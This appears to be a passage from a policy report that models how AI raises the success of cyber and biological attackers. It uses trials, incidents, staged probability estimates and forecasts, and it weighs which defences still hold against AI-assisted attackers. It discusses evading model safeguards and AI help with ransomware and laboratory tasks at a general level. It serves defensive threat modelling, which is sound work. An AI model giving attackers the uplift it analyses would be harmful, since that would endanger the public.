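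The rise was also very recent, or had only just become visible. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still the case on 3 November.

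Future attacks may be more novel. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaws. Attackers using cheap open models in November may not have had anything that capable.

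### Why incidents cannot replace trials

No incident shows how the same attack would have gone without AI, so AWS is making an informed judgement when it says that its attacker's campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. The closest alternative would be to compare the same attackers before and after they adopted AI. This may be possible for some groups, such as a Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's September report that the company links to a group known from earlier public reporting. Even then, better tools or new members could explain an improvement.

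An AI developer sees only its own users, and often only part of what they do. The attacker AWS described divided the work between at least two services, so no single provider would have seen all of it. No developer can monitor someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

The published cases are also a skewed sample, though not always skewed in the same direction. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, which favours successful and ambitious attackers. AWS could study its attacker so closely because that person was careless, which favours unskilled attackers. Someone who tries an attack with AI and gives up after an evening will probably appear in neither kind of report. We therefore have a partial count of successes and almost no count of attempts, so nobody can work out a success rate.

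Outsiders can rarely check the details. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that news organisations repeat them uncritically. The complaint is partly fair. Microsoft had separately described some of the Russian group's methods in July, which supports Anthropic's account of the attack. But only someone with access to the group's conversations with Claude could confirm how much the model contributed.

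The public record contains even less about biological cases. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the September report the industry's first known admission of such misuse. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO refers more cautiously to research that could have led to biological weapons.

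## Changing a threat model in the light of component findings

No trial or incident gives a figure that a defender could copy straight into a threat model. Trials use volunteers and harmless tasks, incidents have no control arm, and both soon describe old AI. A defender or policymaker can still use findings about components, in six steps:

1. Name a class of actor and list the components of expertise it lacks.
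2. Attach the evidence that AI supplies each one, graded as a human trial, an AI-alone run, an incident or an expert estimate.
3. Revise the chance of passing each stage that calls on those components.
4. Find the new bottleneck.
5. Move protection there, preferring measures that work whatever the attacker's skill.
6. Set a date for review.

The first step matters because the same AI helps different actors in different ways. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* separates four classes of actor. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and facilities, so the same information gets them further. Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to obtain, and they can bypass checks on identity and authorisation. States gain proportionally less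 because they start with more, but a modest gain may matter more in absolute terms when they have specialists and advanced equipment to use it. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each class.

### Grading the evidence

Human trials are the strongest evidence of how much difference AI makes to people, and incidents are the best evidence that an ability works against real targets. A test of an AI working alone can cover a new model within days. Expert estimates can cover questions that nobody can test, but they are the easiest to get wrong.

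The table applies the first three steps to one class of actor, an unskilled criminal who attacks small companies.

| Component the actor lacks | Evidence that AI supplies it | Grade | Revised assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fluency | Novices with AI understood small programs about as quickly as experts; fraudulent employees kept programming jobs with Claude's help | Human trial, incident | The actor has it |
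| Tool use | An agent solved all of RAND's challenges with almost no guidance | AI-alone run | The actor has it, once an agent is running |
| Domain judgement | The attacker AWS described kept failing when conditions differed from the plan | Incident | Still missing, for now |
| Cross-platform knowledge | Anthropic's interpretation of its extortion cases | Incident | Uncertain, so no defence should rely on its absence |

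It is reasonable to remove a barrier from a threat model on fairly weak evidence, but to demand stronger evidence before relying on one, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A defender who wrongly assumes that attackers can write good code spends some money unnecessarily, while one who wrongly assumes that they can't may leave a system open to attack.

### Multiplying the stages

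The simplest way to turn pass rates into an overall chance of success is to multiply them. If four stages have pass rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of passing all four is 7.2 per cent.

A pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so help at a stage with pass rate *p* can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/*p*. Perfect help at the 0.9 stage multiplies the overall rate by 1.1, to 8 per cent, while the same help at the 0.2 stage multiplies it by 5, to 36 per cent. After help at the 0.2 stage, the 0.5 stage becomes the bottleneck.

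For defenders, by contrast, halving the pass rate at any stage halves the overall pass rate, even at a stage that nearly everyone passes. The threat model therefore doesn't automatically favour putting every new defence at the bottleneck. The bottleneck is still the first place to look, because it supplies most of the existing protection and a new AI model that removed it would do the most damage.

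Small amounts of help also add up. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model of proteins, describes a disagreement over whether a biological tool matters only if it transforms the chain of steps by itself. It cites earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically, under certain assumptions about how attackers and events are distributed, that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain. If an attempt has to pass five stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, about 3 per cent of attempts succeed. If AI makes two of those stages trivial, three remain and 12.5 per cent succeed.

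An estimate of expected harm should also include the number of attempts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. If AI doubles the number of people who try, expected harm doubles even if nobody becomes more skilled.

Anterola and colleagues also explain when simply multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the wrong answer. Some stages offer alternatives, and an attacker needs only one to work. If a stage has two independent options that each succeed half the time, the attacker has a 75 per cent chance of passing it, and a model that includes only one option will understate the risk. Blocking one option lowers the chance from 75 to 50 per cent, a much smaller drop than a defender might expect from closing off a route completely.

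Pass rates are also correlated, because a person who is good at one stage is often good at the next. Anterola and colleagues handle this by estimating each rate for one class of actor at a time, among those who have already passed the earlier stages. The product of these rates then describes exactly what happens now, but it can still mislead about what would happen with AI. Suppose that half of the people pass each of two stages 90 per cent of the time and the other half pass each 10 per cent of the time. Overall, 41 per cent pass both. Half pass the first stage, so under the 1/*p* rule, perfect help there could double the total to 82 per cent. The total would rise only to 50 per cent, because most of the people who passed the first stage only because of AI would fail the second.

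For biology, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number. They find that existing tests concentrate on information and planning, and that there is no agreed way to measure what AI adds at the later stages. Rather than multiplying by a guess, it is more honest to leave such a stage blank and note what evidence would fill it.

### A worked example from a laboratory exercise

The DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial has enough data on each stage to try out the model. In Rodriguez and colleagues' recount of the AI arm, 60 of 77 people requested materials, 29 of those 60 used the right parts and method, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) completed the task.

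If better advice had led all 60 to the right parts and method, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. The success rate would have doubled from 16 to 32 per cent. The 1/*p* rule gives the same answer, since 29 of the 60 chose correctly, a pass rate of 0.48, and 1/0.48 is about 2.1.

This total depends on two assumptions. The first is that the stages are independent, so correcting the choice of materials doesn't change the bench success rate. The second is that the 31 people whose choice the advice corrected are as skilled at the bench as the 29 who chose correctly without it. If those 31 had succeeded only half as often as the 29, the total would have been about 18. Even if both assumptions hold, the 95 per cent interval around the 41 per cent figure, about 26 to 59 per cent, gives totals from about 16 to 35.

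Perfect bench work with no change in the advice would have produced 29 successes, and the two improvements together would have produced 60. Each improvement adds more successes once the other is in place, so a trial that tests them one at a time will understate their combined effect. All of these figures are for a harmless exercise in a stocked laboratory and don't estimate anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

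### Step-by-step estimates for a cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to build such a model for cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of them, in which a criminal group of about ten people demands a ransom from a small or medium-sized company. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

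The researchers set a baseline for each step without AI, using published data on past attacks. The human experts then judged how AI of various abilities would change it.

| Step | Chance of success without AI (plausible range) | What the human experts argued about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | Weak models would add little; very strong ones might bring success close to 100% |
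| Running programs there | 50% (20–90%) | AI would help the weaker groups, but established ones already have the skill |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% (25–90%) | Success depends mostly on the company's own set-up, which is often poor |
| Moving to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | AI could automate hours of work, but trial and error might set off alarms |
| Disrupting the company's systems | 80% (60–90%) | With very strong AI, only backups or good detection would cause failure |
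| Four other steps | 85–90% each | Not asked |

Multiplying all nine baseline rates gives an overall success rate of 6.4 per cent. To spare the experts work, the researchers didn't ask about the four steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. That is sensible for any one of these steps, because perfect help with it could multiply the overall rate by no more than about 1.2. But the combined success rate for all four is 59 per cent, so perfect help with all of them could multiply the overall rate by 1.7.

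The 6.4 per cent figure looks far more precise than it is. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 0.1 per cent, and multiplying the high ends gives about 43 per cent. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the true value could easily be several times higher or lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The experts' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Some thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business was being accepted by other criminals, who may want a deposit or a reputation. AI doesn't remove that obstacle. Others expected newcomers to work without such partners. The experts also disagreed about whether existing groups would use the time AI saved them to attack more often, or hold back because more attacks would attract more attention.

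For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. These simulated experts also covered the ransomware scenario, and it was they who singled out network segmentation, which divides a network into sections with little or no connection between them, as a barrier that AI could not overcome. They argued that no attacker, however clever, can reach a properly isolated section. They added that attackers already succeed at moving between machines 65 per cent of the time and so have probably used most of the easy paths.

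The first point is sound, but five characters played by one model are closer to one opinion than five. The human experts disagreed widely about this step, and they noted that most small companies do little segmentation anyway. Yu and colleagues' penetration tests also count against a general rule, because testers with AI were far more likely to get from the outer section of the network to the internal one. Isolation stops an attacker when there is no way through, but AI can help to find one that somebody has left open.

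In the models of the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than highly skilled ones, or the reverse. In two scenarios, estimated risk fell with the AI of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts tending to give narrower ranges than the baseline. In the one scenario that both humans and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk. The models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI.

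The paper's account of AI is also out of date. It compares the models of autumn 2025 with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in two benchmarks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had reported scores of about 93 per cent on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. The paper's estimates for the hypothetical AI are now probably more relevant than its estimates for the autumn 2025 models.

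### From a trial result to the risk of an outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect a laboratory trial to the harm a threat model describes. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, before they knew the results of the Active Site trial, to predict what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. Their median forecast was 12 per cent without AI, against an actual 6.6 per cent, and 27 per cent with AI, against an actual 5.2 per cent.

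The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, so chance could explain the differences, but the result does not support the idea that experts in a field are the best judges of what beginners will achieve.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that human activity would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of them said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more. They then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25 per cent of AI users and 5 per cent of controls succeeded. Given that fivefold uplift, their median estimate roughly doubled to 0.7 per cent.

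A fivefold increase in novices' success raises risk less than fivefold if much of the risk doesn't depend on that success. Suppose that 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points rises in step with novices' success and the other 0.2 doesn't change. The fivefold increase then brings the total to 0.7 per cent. With the same split, the risk would be 1.2 per cent if half of the novices succeeded, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3. So they answered roughly as if a third of the original risk depended on what novices can do, though none of them may have reasoned this way, and a group's median needn't reflect any one person's view.

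"Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so these are not forecasts of attacks alone. They are more useful for judging how much a new trial should change a threat model than for setting the model's starting point.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing the real results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Any forecaster who lowered an estimate because novices seemed to lack hands-on skill has reason to reconsider in light of the later review of the notebooks.

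### Novices or trained people?

Threat modelers disagree about whom AI makes more dangerous. One side emphasizes novices because people without training in biology or computer security vastly outnumber those with it. If the wish to do harm is equally common in both groups, nearly everyone who has it is a novice, and even a small rise in a novice's chance of success could lead to many more successful attacks.

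The other side argues that uplift should appear first among trained people, because they are closer to succeeding. Someone who lacks only one component may need only one good answer from AI, and will know how to ask for it and whether to believe it. Companies and governments that wait for a trial in which novices succeed will miss this earlier warning.

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an attack has five stages. A trained person passes each of four stages 90 per cent of the time and the remaining one 10 per cent of the time, while a novice passes each stage 20 per cent of the time. For every trained person willing to attack, there are 1,000 willing novices.

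| | One trained person | 1,000 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success each, without AI | 6.6% | 0.03% |
| With AI that solves one stage | 66% | 0.16% |
| With AI that solves two stages | 73% | 0.8% |
| Extra successes when AI solves one stage | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Extra successes when AI solves two stages | 0.7 | 7.7 |

Once AI solves the one stage that a trained person finds difficult, it has given that person most of the help they can use. Novices benefit more with each further stage it solves, and because there are so many of them, they soon account for most of the extra successes. With one stage solved, the two groups are close enough that a modest change in the assumptions would change which group adds more successes. For instance, trained people would add more than novices if they were three times as likely to be willing.

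Past attacks give some support for worrying about trained people. People with graduate degrees led the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a senior scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. The strongest counterargument is that these cases come from a time when only trained people could get far, so we can't infer from them who will try once that changes. Aum's biological attacks also failed, which suggests that a degree in a related subject left its members further from success than those who worry about trained people assume.

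The best reply to the argument from numbers is that willingness may not be equally common in both groups, and that most people who intend violence will choose something simpler than a long technical project. A threat model should count only the people who might attempt a particular kind of attack, who may be a tiny fraction of those who wish to do harm. Nobody has good data on that fraction for either group.

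In cyber work, trials have found gains for both novices and experienced testers. Aguirre and colleagues measured larger gains among novices, though with great uncertainty. In Yu and colleagues' study, experienced testers with an agent more than doubled their average score. Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the extra harm in their cyber model to low-skilled attackers, who make the most attempts. They acknowledge that this share results from how they divided the baseline, so it isn't independent evidence.

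AI companies have partly accepted both arguments. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds at which three of them strengthen their biological safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a lower threshold for help to people with little training and a higher one for help to experts, while Google DeepMind had only one, for actors with low to medium resources. The lower thresholds are worded similarly, but Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its own.

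A threat model can follow the same plan and keep a separate line for each class. Trials with trained people then give early warning, and trials with novices indicate how widely an ability has spread.

### Which defences depend on attackers' lack of skill

Jia and colleagues argue that defenders should not rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for security. Defenders can also check whether their other measures would still work if AI gave the attacker the missing expertise.

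| Defence | Does it depend on the attacker's lack of skill? |
|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Hardly, if suppliers apply it consistently |
| Control of materials | Partly |
| Patching | No, for flaws that the manufacturer knows about |
| Segmentation | No where isolation is complete; otherwise yes |
| Detection | Partly |
| Model safeguards | Largely |

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. The check is the same whether the customer is a novice or a professor. Its effectiveness depends on how many suppliers take part and how thorough they are, and governments can influence both directly.

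Controls on materials work in two ways. They keep some people from getting what they need, whatever their skill. They also force others to use poor substitutes, which takes additional expertise, as Ouagrham-Gormley found in state weapons programmes. This second effect will weaken if AI supplies the expertise. Authorities that tolerate gaps in a control because few people could exploit them should reassess those gaps.

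Neither measure protects much against insiders with legitimate access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that such insiders make safeguards on AI models less effective. The institution itself has to guard against them through vetting, restricted access and records of who used what.

Patching a known flaw stops attackers of every skill level from using it, which is one reason Aguirre and colleagues recommend it. But patches are often installed too late. Murray and colleagues cite British government findings that criminals often have working code to exploit a flaw within a week of the patch's release, while a tenth of devices may still lack the patch four months later. A company that relied on attackers being slow to write that code was relying on a shortage of code fluency, which AI is ending. Patching also can't help with flaws that only the attacker has found, so companies need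 segmentation and backups too. Backups stored out of an intruder's reach limit the damage whatever the intruder's skill.

Detection that looks for beginners' mistakes depends on the attacker's lack of skill. Systems that watch for steps an attacker has to take regardless of skill, such as copying large amounts of data, should hold up better. Murray and colleagues' experts thought that AI working by trial and error might set off more alarms, but that by speeding up an attack it might leave less time to respond. They expected automated detection to reduce the advantage of speed. Aguirre and colleagues expect AI to make attackers more persistent, so a blocked attempt is weaker evidence than before that the attacker has given up.

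Safeguards on AI models mainly stop people who don't know how to get round them or run their own model, so they are more useful against inexperienced users, who received most of the refusals in Tang and colleagues' contest, than against a skilled team. Anterola and colleagues represent safeguards as a multiplier on total harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's service, lower when only vetted users have access, and sometimes higher when anyone can download the model. Their values are guesses, and they call for audits of how often people evade identity checks and monitoring.

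### Setting a date for review

A yearly review of the threat model would have been too slow in 2026. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed an average of 16 steps on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step practice network and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

A calendar date therefore works best as the latest time for a review, with certain events prompting an earlier one. For the unskilled criminal in the earlier table, domain judgement is the entry most likely to change. A trial in which novices with an agent recovered from unexpected failures would be enough reason to revise it, as would an incident in which someone with no background did the same.

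For laboratory work, the obvious trigger for revising a threat model is a repeat of the Active Site trial with current models. For a repeat in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters gave a median prediction that 7 per cent of AI users would complete the core tasks, and three-quarters of them expected no more than 7.5 per cent. They expected 11 per cent by 2030. A result of 15 per cent would therefore be well above what most of them expected, and anyone whose threat model relies on similar expectations should revise it without waiting for the next scheduled revision.
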